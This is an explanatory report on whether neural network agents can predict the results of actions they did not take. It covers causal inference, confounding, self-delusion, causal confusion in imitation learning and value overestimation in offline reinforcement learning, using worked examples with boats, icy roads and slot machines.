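# Can neural network agents predict what their other actions would do?

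## What does it mean to predict the outcome of an action not taken?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. Many agents are now built around a neural network, which learns mostly from records of what happened after the agent or someone else took an action. Choosing well seems to require more than that, because an agent weighing two actions needs some idea of what each would lead to, even though it will take only one of them.

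Researchers in causal inference, reinforcement learning (training agents through reward) and interpretability (studying what trained networks compute internally) have all studied whether networks learn to predict the outcomes of actions not taken, but they don't share a vocabulary. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

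### One decision, one outcome

Suppose a boat has to reach a mooring and can head either north or east. A current runs on three days in ten, but nobody on board can see whether it is running. If there is no current, the boat reaches the mooring by heading east and misses it by heading north. If the current is running, it carries a northbound boat straight to the mooring and sweeps an eastbound one past it. This is a simpler version of the running example in *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper on how to predict the results of other actions in a single event, and the numbers here are only illustrative.

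Suppose a boat heads east and misses its target. Nobody can observe what would have happened if it had headed north, because nobody can return to the same minute and the same water to try it. A log of a thousand trips records one heading and one result for each trip, so it never includes the same boat in the same current on both headings.

The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to the action it takes. In a neural agent, the network computes that rule. The state, written s, is the situation of the environment at one moment, here the boat's position. The transition function gives the probability P(s' | s, a) that the environment moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. The boat reaches the mooring with probability 0.7 if it goes east and 0.3 if it goes north. The current is not part of s here, so its effect appears as chance.

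Here, a world model is any approximation of the transition function, whether in a separate module or implicit in the policy. Others use the term more broadly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the concept loosely defined and includes learned representations of an environment's structure or state as well as its dynamics. Li and colleagues use a deliberately minimal definition, which requires only a representation of the current state. Neither definition is strict enough for a question about the results of actions.

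A model-free agent is trained to act without a separate component that predicts the environment. The term describes how engineers built the agent, not what the network computes after training. Li and colleagues mention reports of model-free navigation agents containing map-like representations that nobody had built in.

If a network predicts the results of actions, there are two obvious places to look for these predictions. One is its hidden activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. The other, found only in language models, is the model's reasoning steps, the text it writes before its answer or action and can then read.

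### Three questions about the same boat

*What will happen next?* This is ordinary prediction, P(s' | s), which takes the agent's habits as given. Suppose the policy heads east nine times in ten, with no information about the current. The chance of reaching the mooring is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. A network could output 0.66 on every trip and be perfectly calibrated without representing any difference between the headings, because the figure would be the same if both headings succeeded 66% of the time. This is an on-policy prediction, since it holds only while the agent acts as it usually does.

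The answer to "What would happen if the boat headed north?" is an interventional prediction, written P(s' | s, do(a)). It gives the probability of an outcome if the action were imposed, averaged over the hidden conditions that might hold. The probability of success is 0.3 for north and 0.7 for east, and an agent needs these two numbers to compare its options before it acts. The "do" distinguishes this probability from the success rate of northbound trips in a log, which can differ. If a skipper who could sense the current had gone north only when it ran, every northbound trip in the log would have succeeded, a distortion known as confounding.

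Suppose the boat went east and missed the mooring. Where it would have ended up that day had it gone north is an individual counterfactual. Let the next state be F(s, a, u), where s is the state, a is the action, and u is the hidden disturbance. An interventional prediction averages over the possible values of u, while the individual counterfactual is F(s, north, u) with u held at its value in the actual event. An eastbound boat misses only when the current is running, so the current was running that day, and the boat would have reached the mooring with probability 1 had it gone north.

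So for the same boat and the same heading, 0.3 and 1 are both correct. East was the better decision, even though it was the worse heading that day. *Counterfactual World Models* says a main reason to want individual counterfactuals is that they separate bad decisions from bad luck. The answer was easy to find here only because the description of the river states what the current does to both headings. The same paper proves that records of single trips do not contain this link between the outcomes of the two headings.

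### Pearl's ladder, and a word with two uses

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in a hierarchy, often called the ladder of causation. In Pearl (2018), *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the bottom level is association, or seeing, written P(y | x). An example is "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" The middle level is intervention, or doing, written P(y | do(x), z), as in "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" The top level is counterfactuals, written P(y_x | x', y'), which is the probability that y would have occurred under x given that x' and y' actually occurred. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a question at this level.

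Answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. Even a well-run drug trial does not settle questions at the top level because, as Pearl points out, nobody can re-run the experiment on the treated patients to see how they would have done without the drug. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) later proved that for almost all systems of causal mechanisms, in a technical sense of "almost all", data from a lower level leave questions at a higher level undetermined. They also distinguish the upper two levels by tense. Questions at the middle level are about what would happen, and questions at the top level are about what would have happened. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, apply this distinction to an agent's choices. Whether braking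 hard will avoid an accident is an interventional question, and whether the hard braking was what prevented the accident is a counterfactual one.

It is not obvious where a neural network belongs on this ladder. Pearl put the deep learning of 2018 at the bottom, arguing that a system that only optimises some property of its observed data stays there however much data it has. But he also wrote that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by performing their own actions, and Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues list reinforcement learning next to intervention in their table of the hierarchy. An agent that tries out actions collects a kind of data that a network trained on recordings does not. Experiments are needed to find out whether the trained network retains what it could have learned from those data.

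Strictly, "counterfactual" belongs to the top of the ladder, but in practice people often use it for interventional predictions too. Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, apply it to a video model's forecasts of what the next frame would look like if an object moved to the right. That question doesn't refer to an outcome already observed, and the paper itself places the act of prompting the model on the ladder's middle level. *Counterfactual World Models*, despite its nearly identical name, uses the phrase in a different sense and includes a footnote to distinguish the two. The looser usage is partly excusable because an interventional question can always be rephrased as a counterfactual one, though the reverse translation fails. Pearl himself rephrases "what will happen if we double the price?" as a question about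 what would happen had the price been twice its current value.

This report uses "counterfactual prediction" for any prediction about an action not taken, and uses the two narrower terms where the difference between them matters. For an agent about to choose, the interventional kind is mostly the relevant one.

### When a prediction counts as grounded

Suppose a network's output for the northerly heading is 0.3, the correct value. That could still be an accident. Perhaps the network has never met a northbound trip and outputs 0.3 for anything unfamiliar. Or perhaps the figure is sound and plays no part in how the boat steers. The working term here for a prediction with neither defect is a *grounded prediction*, and it has to pass three tests:

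1. It is right about the real environment for actions the agent did not take.
2. It is right because of how the network learned it.
3. The agent's choice depends on it.

The test of learning is the hardest to define precisely. A rough practical version is whether training would have led to a different prediction if the river had behaved differently. The network with the default of 0.3 fails, since it would have produced 0.3 on any river. A network that had tried both headings many times would pass. The agent doesn't need to have made the trips itself. A language model that had read accounts by people who sailed there would presumably pass too, because a different river would have led to different accounts.

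An agent's choice can also depend on a false prediction. Suppose a network's output for north is 0.9, the boat heads north because of it, and the prediction is wrong. The agent does use a world model, but an inaccurate one, and an experiment that tested only whether the choice depends on the prediction would not detect the error.

This definition is the reference's own, and the literature has no settled one. The most similar work is probably *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, in which the philosopher Jacqueline Harding asks when part of a network represents a property of its input. She gives three criteria: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could at least in principle misrepresent the property. Her criterion of use is close to the third test above. She also draws on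 an account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which representations help to explain behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. That account is a precedent for the second test.

Harding offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient. Not everyone accepts all of them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the need for a misrepresentation criterion and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general. The idea of use has more support. According to *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several disciplines talk about representation, information that could in principle be decoded may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it.

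Li and colleagues' "learned" and "causal" conditions sound like the second and third tests but differ from them. Their "learned" condition requires that no equally simple function could compute the same quantity directly from the network's input. A prediction can meet this condition and still be wrong about the river.

### Probes and activation interventions

Researchers can't tell what several thousand activations represent just by looking at them, so they usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a specific quantity from hidden activations. For the boat, a researcher would run the agent on many trips and record the activations and the boat's true position at each moment. She would then train the probe, often just a weighted sum of the activations, to recover the position, and test it on trips that weren't used in training. The agent's network stays fixed throughout. The probe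 has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the position itself, and we would then learn little about the network from its success.

Even a simple probe can mislead in two ways. The first is that the quantity may already be in the input. If the boat receives its coordinates from a satellite, a probe will find them in the activations whether or not the network uses them. Li and colleagues raise this problem about a well-known finding that language models' activations contain linear representations of geography. They point out that statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of such facts, so it takes further work to show that the network learned it. One check, proposed by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to replace the network's computation with a random function of the input and see whether a probe does just as well.

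The other risk is that the network contains the information but doesn't use it. Activations have many dimensions, so some weighted sum of them could easily track a feature of the world even if the rest of the network never uses that sum.

An activation intervention addresses this second risk. The researcher changes the hidden activations during a run, lets the network continue, and sees whether behaviour changes as predicted. In a classic 2017 case, retold by Li and colleagues, researchers studied a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose value tracked whether the review was favourable. When they held it at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. So the neuron's value affected at least the tone of the output, but it did not determine which character came next.

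Changing a single variable inside a network is seldom simple. *Compact but Moving* (2026), which covers interventions in networks that predict an environment step by step, notes that meaningful variables may be spread across many activations, so that no single neuron can be changed to alter one. Showing that a network uses some piece of information requires changing that information without changing anything else in the activations, which is harder the more entangled they are. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, several layers may also read and rewrite the same information, so changing it at one layer may not be enough.

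### A chart of the present is not a forecast

Suppose a probe reads the boat's position from the network's activations with high accuracy, and when a researcher shifts the encoded position a kilometre south, the boat steers as if it were there. These results would show that the network represents where the boat is and that its choice depends on this, but not that the network has a model of the river.

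That result is compatible with a policy that contains no forecast. A network could work out its position and then apply a fixed association from positions to headings, learned over thousands of rewarded trips. Shifting the position would change the heading, as observed, but nothing in the network would need to correspond to where the northerly heading would have taken the boat. Li and colleagues explicitly leave the effects of actions out of their definition and defer them to future work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network holds a simplified floor plan with the robot's place in it.

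*Compact but Moving* notes that older theories of decision-making under partial observation set a stricter standard for a useful state, which must preserve whatever information the relevant futures depend on. A network that met this standard would have all the information needed to predict the outcome of heading north, but it might never use that information to make the prediction.

Evidence of a prediction has to vary with the action. A probe should recover one destination for east and another for north from the same position, including on trips where the boat went east. If a researcher alters the encoded destination for north while leaving the encoded position unchanged, the boat's choice of heading should change accordingly.

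## Why can a network fit its data and still be wrong about its actions?

A network can match every frequency in its training records and still mispredict the result of an action it is about to take. The records show what followed when somebody chose the action for a reason, and whatever gave them that reason may also have affected the result. This is called confounding, and the skipper who went north only when the current ran was an extreme case of it.

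### Fast cars on icy roads

Suppose a driver makes the same trip every day. The road is dry on half the days and icy on the other half. The driver can see which it is, and goes fast on 90% of dry days and 10% of icy ones. A network learns from a log that lists the speed and whether the car arrived safely, but not the state of the road. The chance of a safe arrival depends on both:

| | Dry road | Icy road |
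|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Slow | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A driver's log covers 2,000 days, half of them icy. The driver goes fast on 900 dry days, arriving safely on 855, and on 100 icy days, arriving safely on 35. So 890 of the 1,000 fast trips end safely, a rate of 0.89. The driver goes slowly on the other 100 dry days, arriving safely on 90, and on the other 900 icy days, arriving safely on 720. So 810 of the 1,000 slow trips end safely, a rate of 0.81, which makes fast driving look safer in the log.

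Suppose the network now drives without any information about the road. If it goes fast every day, half of its trips are on ice, and it arrives safely with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.65. If it goes slowly every day, the probability is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.85. Fast driving is much worse, and it looked good only because the driver mostly went fast when the roads were dry.

Written out, with r for the state of the road, the two quantities are:

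P(safe | fast) = Σ_r P(safe | fast, r) P(r | fast)

P(safe | do(fast)) = Σ_r P(safe | fast, r) P(r)

The two sums use the same success rates but different weights. In the log, dry roads get a weight of 0.9 and icy roads 0.1, because the road was dry 90% of the time when the driver went fast. A network that goes fast every day drives on dry and icy roads equally often, so each gets a weight of 0.5.

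More data would not help, since a longer log only brings the estimate closer to 0.89. Testing the network on held-out trips would not expose the error either, because the same driver made them. The 0.89 is correct as an on-policy prediction about that driver, but a network that uses it to choose a speed will arrive safely on 65% of days, compared with 85% for the driver.

The log also contains no sign of the problem. A region without ice, where fast trips really do succeed 89% of the time and slow ones 81%, would produce the same log, and a network trained there would output the same two numbers. Those numbers would be right there but wrong in the icy region, and nobody could tell from the log which region it came from.

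### When a good fit is enough

Let x be the network's input, a the action and u the hidden conditions. Fitting the data gives the right interventional prediction if

P(u | x, a) = P(u | x).

In words, once the input is known, the action carries no further information about the hidden conditions. The two sums above then have the same weights, so they are equal. This condition fails in the driver's log, because the probability of ice is 0.5 overall but 0.1 on days when the driver went fast.

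One way to meet the condition is to put the state of the road into the network's input. The network can then learn the four figures in the table separately. This works only if somebody knows that ice matters and can record it.

Randomising the action doesn't require this knowledge. Suppose the driver tosses a coin each morning to decide the speed. Over 2,000 days, about 500 fast trips fall on dry roads, with 475 safe arrivals, and about 500 fall on icy roads, with 175 safe arrivals. The log now contains 650 safe arrivals in 1,000 fast trips, which gives the 0.65 we wanted. For slow trips, it contains 450 + 400 = 850 safe arrivals in 1,000. This works because the coin toss is unrelated to ice or any other hidden condition, including ones nobody has thought of.

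An agent that learns from its own trips is in a similar position. It computes its action from its input, perhaps with a random draw, so the action can't contain information about the road that the input lacks. Its records are therefore free of this kind of confounding, provided that the part of the network making the predictions receives everything the policy received. (The records must also contain each action in each kind of situation, which is a separate requirement.)

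### Self-delusion

Many agents start out as sequence models, which predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. A sequence model trained on records of an expert at work learns to predict the expert's next action, and engineers can turn it into an agent by carrying out the actions it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this step can fail even when the model predicts the expert perfectly.

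The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model without this knowledge learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. In those records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to act, it therefore picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

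Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The expert's action was evidence about the boxes because the expert knew what was in them. The model draws its own action at random, so that action is not evidence about the boxes. But it occupies the same place in the sequence as the expert's action would, and it affects the model's next prediction in the same way.

The same thing happens on the road. A sequence model trained on the driver's log samples "fast" with probability 0.5. Before it does so, its predictions imply a probability of 0.5 that the road is dry. Once "fast" is in the sequence, Bayes' rule gives

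P(dry | fast) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The weather has not changed, but the model now predicts a safe arrival with probability 0.89 instead of 0.65.

The error also affects later choices. Suppose the trip has two legs with the same road surface, and the driver in the records chose a speed separately for each leg. After the model samples "fast" on the first leg, its probability of "fast" on the second rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, even though it has received no information about the road. If it samples "fast" again, the implied probability of a dry road rises to about 0.99.

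Ortega and colleagues simulated this drift with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert chose the best machine on 60% of rounds and each of the others on 10%. A model of this expert then played 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When the model counted its own past choices as evidence, it chose the third machine 19 times in one run, although that machine paid out only five times. In another run it chose the second machine on most rounds, and in the remaining run it found the best one. These three runs illustrate the problem but are too few to show how often it occurs.

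### Actions as interventions

The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions. For an action a and a result o, ordinary conditioning gives the probability of each road condition r as

P(r | a, o) ∝ P(r) P(a | r) P(o | r, a),

while the version with an intervention is

P(r | do(a), o) ∝ P(r) P(o | r, a).

The formula no longer includes the term P(a | r), the chance that the expert would have chosen this action on this kind of road. The agent can still learn from the result of its action, but not from having taken it.

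Suppose the agent drives the first leg fast and it goes badly, but the car can continue. This is strong evidence of ice. An agent that treats its action as an intervention lowers its probability of a dry road from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.65), or about 0.07, and would drive the second leg fast with probability 0.16. An agent that treats its action as evidence still gives a dry road a probability of 0.41, and would drive the second leg fast with probability 0.43. In the slot-machine simulation, all three runs that used interventions were choosing the best machine almost every time by the last five rounds.

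A trained network has no separate term P(a | r) to delete, so Ortega and colleagues changed the training instead. At the start of each episode, the trainer draws a hidden condition and shows it to the expert but not to the network. The network outputs probabilities for the expert's next action and samples its own action from them. The expert then reveals the action it would have taken, and the network's error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that action. The trainer sends the network's action, not the expert's, to the environment, and calculates the network's error on the result in the same way.

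The error on results is a *factual* signal, because the result occurred. The error on actions is a *counterfactual* signal, because nobody carries out the expert's action. (It concerns what the expert would do, so it is not an individual counterfactual about what the environment would have done.)

This works for the same reason as the coin. The network samples its actions without access to the hidden condition, so over many episodes those actions carry no information about the condition beyond what earlier results already gave. On the road, half of its fast first legs would be on ice, and the factual signal would push its prediction towards 0.65. Ortega and colleagues proved that a flexible enough network has the lowest error when it treats every past action as an intervention.

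The drawback is that the expert must know the hidden condition and be available throughout training. A file of old demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the network samples "slow" where the recorded driver went fast, the file doesn't contain the rest of that trip. The trainer can't continue with another trip that began slowly, because it probably took place on ice. A bigger file would have the same problem, and Ortega and colleagues left learning from such files as an open question. They also noted that self-delusion is negligible when the observations reveal the hidden condition, as images from a camera pointed at the road might.

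### Language models and their own words

A language model's actions are the words it produces. The people who wrote its training text often knew things that the text leaves out, which causes the same confounding. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and, with little evidence, samples "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually looked it up, so once the name is in the text, it can raise the model's probability that Maxwell is the author. The sentences that follow then build on the mistake.

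Douglas and colleagues proposed fixing self-delusion by retraining the model on its own actions and their results, which doesn't require an expert. The model chose those actions without the hidden information, so they meet the condition above. The researchers proved that repeated retraining eliminates self-delusion in the limit, and found that retraining reduced it in small networks trained on simple games. They suggest this may be one reason why reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on their own outputs, makes them more capable.

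It is hard to say how much of the problem survives in current language models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives indirect evidence from a task set on a grid. The researchers inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning saying that a second look at the grid favoured the model's second-choice action. When the model's probability for the action it eventually took was below 0.7, its top choice switched to the inserted action every time. When the probability was 0.95 or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. No second look had taken place, so the model's choice followed a report of evidence that didn't exist. But the researchers wrote the sentence, and one the model had sampled might have less effect.

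### Mistaking luck for skill

Records often mix good and bad behaviour. One popular way to extract the good behaviour is to train a sequence model on actions and their returns (the total reward that followed), then use it to predict which action goes with a high return. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed that a network can fit its data and still be wrong about its actions even when the actions in the data were chosen at random. In their gambling game, one action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but returns −2.5 on average. Among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and earns (1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) = −0.17 on average. This happens because selecting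 the episodes that paid 1 leaves out the lost gambles, which are the evidence that gambling loses money on average.

Choosing speeds by coin toss would not fix this problem for the driving network. The coin-toss log contains 650 safe fast trips and 850 safe slow ones, so a model asked for a safe arrival would go fast 43% of the time. Driving slowly is clearly better, though, for a network that has no information about the road.

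Paster and colleagues proved that a model using this method can reliably achieve a goal if and only if knowing that an episode reached the goal doesn't help predict how the environment responded to the actions in it. In the gambling game, a return of 1 fails this test because anyone who knows the return also knows that the gamble won. Their alternative, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups whose labels don't help predict the environment's responses. It then conditions on each group's average return, so wins and losses from the same gamble are averaged together.

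In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the best possible score was 1, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and ESPER scored 0.81. Conservative Q-Learning, an established method that estimates the value of each action, scored 0.70. Using all five million frames of data instead of 5% of them made no difference to the model conditioned on returns. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that conditioning on returns finds the best policy only under strict assumptions, including that the environment has almost no randomness.

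More recent theory supports the method, at least for small improvements. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that exactly imitating the actions in successful episodes never lowers the success rate, but it may barely raise it. In his example, two options succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. If an agent starts by choosing each equally often, imitating the successes raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, about 1% of the available gain. For the coin-toss log, imitation would raise the rate from 0.75 to about 0.763, while driving slowly every day would achieve 0.85.

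Russo's guarantee assumes that whoever made the records chose actions based only on the recorded state, which the original driver did not do. In the driver's log, 890 of the 1,700 safe trips were fast. A network that imitated the safe trips would therefore go fast 52% of the time and arrive safely on 74.5% of days, slightly less often than if it chose its speed by tossing a coin.

These results matter for language models because, as Russo points out, developers now routinely fine-tune them on their own successful answers. Text generation itself involves no luck, since adding a given word to a given text always produces the same longer text. But luck is presumably involved when a model also messages people or calls unreliable software.

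Douglas and colleagues found a related error that comes from the agent's own future choices. In their game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the games they open with a diamond, because they usually spoil the sequence later. A model trained on those players and asked for a win will open with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow an opening diamond with two more. Its prediction of how often an opening diamond wins is correct for the random players but too low for the model itself. Retraining the model on its own games corrects this gradually, and by the definitions in the paper the share of opening diamonds rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

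### Copying the brake light

Giving the network more of what the expert could see would solve the icy-road problem, but extra information can cause other problems. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic demonstration. In its example, a network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, and the recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings well by braking when the light is on and ignoring the pedestrian in the road. But when the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so a network that waits for the light never starts braking.

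To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard control tasks and video games, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. They trained identical networks with and without this addition, and all of them predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. When the networks had to play, those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score or never reached it. In Pong, the networks that played worse had lower error on held-out recordings.

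De Haan and colleagues saw the same pattern in another group's results from a realistic driving simulator. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out data better than one without it, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when driving in the simulator, it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision counts varied widely.

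Here the network implicitly mispredicts what the expert driver would do if somebody switched the light on. It can make this mistake without predicting anything about what braking does. As with the icy road, held-out recordings can't reveal the fault, because the light and the brake go together in all of them.

In 2019, De Haan and colleagues addressed this problem by training one network that could act on any subset of its inputs. They then ran it in the environment with different subsets switched on and kept the subset that gave the highest reward. On the two simpler control tasks, this closed most of the gap within tens of episodes. The method relied on inputs that separate cleanly into meaningful variables, and they tested it in deliberately simplified settings.

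Later researchers have looked for less demanding remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses networks that repeat the expert's previous action, using a method that needs no interaction with the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues used control over the starting conditions to work out which inputs to hide.

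Robots still have this problem. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a two-armed robot that learned to pass a cube from one arm to the other but did far worse after a mild change to its surroundings. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports a flying robot whose network copied the last velocity command. When the developers withheld that command, the network relied on the measured velocity instead, which contains much the same information.

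### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

Despite these problems, a network trained only on recordings might learn how to experiment if the recordings include experiments, and then find out for itself what its actions do in a new situation. Pearl's 2018 paper comes close to saying that a network can't learn what actions do from recordings alone. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) replies that learning passively is different from learning from purely observational data, since someone who reads a scientific paper learns from experimental results without having done the experiment.

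The main test used systems of five variables, A to E, connected by random cause-and-effect links. An expert first set each variable in turn to a high or low value and recorded what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention based on these results. The network learned only by imitating records of this expert. The expert's experiments followed a fixed routine with a random starting point and random settings, so its choice of experiment carried no information about the links. Its final choice depended on results that the network also received as input. The records therefore met the condition under which a good fit is enough.

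To rule out memorisation, Lampinen and colleagues excluded from training every system in which D influenced E, even indirectly. They tested the network on systems where D was the main route for influencing E. The network carried out its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules. Two of these rules used only correlations, and the other two repeated or adjusted whichever experiment had seemed to work best.

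Networks did much worse if they ran no experiments at test time, or could only observe the variables without setting them. Performance also depended on the variety of the training records. The main results came from training on 1,277 different patterns of links. With 428 patterns the network did worse on new systems, and with 195 it did badly and showed signs of overfitting. A network trained on linear systems and tested on nonlinear ones still achieved over 75% of the best possible reward.

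Lampinen and colleagues also found that written explanations can undo confounding. In one task, the rewarded object in the training records always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When the researchers later separated the features, those networks tended to choose the object with the odd shape.

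The language model they tested, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, was trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples of experimenting to find which of three features earned a reward, and the answer was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then solve a new case where the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning steps. The result was somewhat fragile. The researchers picked the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition, and performance fell sharply for one of the three features when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it had found the answer.

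So Pearl's barrier holds for records that contain only observations, but many records, including much of what language models read, contain more than observations. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were small, had no feedback loops, and allowed few possible experiments. They still expect agents that also learn from their own actions to be more robust, and they don't claim that confounding is no longer a problem for passive learners.

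They also measured only what the network did. Its training never required it to predict the value of E after an intervention, and nobody searched its hidden activations for such a prediction. It may have computed one or learned a good rule for turning a list of experimental results into a choice. Either would help only when the agent can safely experiment before acting. A driving network that had learned to test its brakes before setting off could detect the ice, go fast on dry days and slowly on icy ones, and arrive safely 87.5% of the time. This strategy would be of little use if the only possible experiment were the trip itself.

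## What does a network predict for an action it has never tried?

A network outputs a prediction for any action it can accept as input, even one that never occurred in its training data. Suppose a network is trained on records showing that a boat went 2, 4 and 6 knots at throttle settings 1, 2 and 3. For setting 10 it might predict 20 knots, continuing the straight line, or 8 knots, if its output levels off above setting 4. Both patterns fit the records exactly. Since the records contain no trip at setting 10, which pattern the network learns depends on its architecture, its random starting weights and its other training data.

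The problem here is poor coverage. Coverage is the degree to which the training data contain each action in each kind of situation. Poor coverage means there are few or no records, whereas confounding can make even a large number of records misleading. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap formally. A dataset supports an estimate of the transition function only for the pairs of states and actions it contains. Many models agree with the data on those pairs but disagree with each other on other pairs.

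Generalisation can still produce a grounded prediction. For setting 2.5, the network would probably output about 5 knots. If the boat had a weaker engine, the recorded speeds at settings 2 and 3 would have been lower, and so would this prediction. The prediction for setting 10 depends much less on the real boat, because the records contain no information about where its speed levels off.

### Why a low estimate can last forever

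Many agents trained by reinforcement learning estimate each action's value, written Q, which is the total reward they can expect after taking it. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between an option that pays $5 and one that pays $10. It has often tried the $5 option and values it at 5, but it has never tried the $10 option, which still has its starting value of 0.

A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, will choose the $5 option every time. It expects $5 and gets $5, so its on-policy predictions are perfect. Its estimate of 0 for the second option is badly wrong, but the agent never corrects it because it would have to try that option to do so. A grounded prediction must be right because of how the network learned it, and this estimate fails that test because it would still be 0 if the second option paid $1,000.

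Exploration, which here means occasionally choosing at random, breaks the loop. After each trial, the agent moves its value part of the way towards the reward r it received:

Q ← Q + 0.5 (r − Q)

The 0.5 is the learning rate. The first exploratory trial of the $10 option raises its value from 0 to 5, which ties with the $5 option. The second raises it to 7.5. After that, the greedy choice is the $10 option, and its value climbs towards 10 without further exploration. If the agent picks at random in 10% of rounds, it picks the $10 option this way in 5% of all rounds, so the two trials take about 40 rounds on average (assuming it breaks the tie in favour of the $5 option).

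An agent that can act will usually discover its overestimates, because it acts on them, but it may never discover its underestimates. Suppose a third option pays nothing but starts with an estimated value of 20. The greedy agent tries it at once. The estimate falls to 10, then 5, then 2.5, and the agent then stops choosing it.

Greedy agents do sometimes succeed. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) analyses cases where they choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs but know something in advance about how the payoffs are related. The greedy agent succeeds when trying an inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. For example, an agent that knew one of its two options paid $10 would learn from a single $5 payment that it had picked the wrong one. But the paper proves that any reasonable algorithm would also succeed in such cases, so little of the success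 is due to the greedy rule.

### Maximising over errors

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log and can't try any actions itself. Overestimates then become the problem, because nothing corrects them.

Suppose a log contains plenty of data on one action, which is worth 6, and none on ten others, each worth 5. For each of the ten, the network's estimate is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low, independently of the others. These estimates are right on average, but the probability that at least one of them is 8 is 1 − (1/2)^10, or more than 99.9%. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore almost always choose an untried action estimated at 8 but worth 5, instead of the one worth 6.

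The error also spreads to actions that are in the log. In Q-learning, the training target for a recorded action is

r + γ max_a' Q(s', a'),

the immediate reward plus the highest value available in the next state, where γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. If the highest value belongs to an untried action and is too high, the recorded action that led there becomes overvalued too, then the action before that, and so on.

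*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) demonstrated this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The experiments used a standard algorithm in which one network estimates values and another learns to choose actions with high values. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same data at the same time, but only the first chose the actions. The second agent did worse in every trial. In another, an agent learned from a log of a million steps by an expert. It soon began taking actions the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. In a third, the logged actions had a lot of random variation, but the agent's value estimates were still unstable and it performed poorly.

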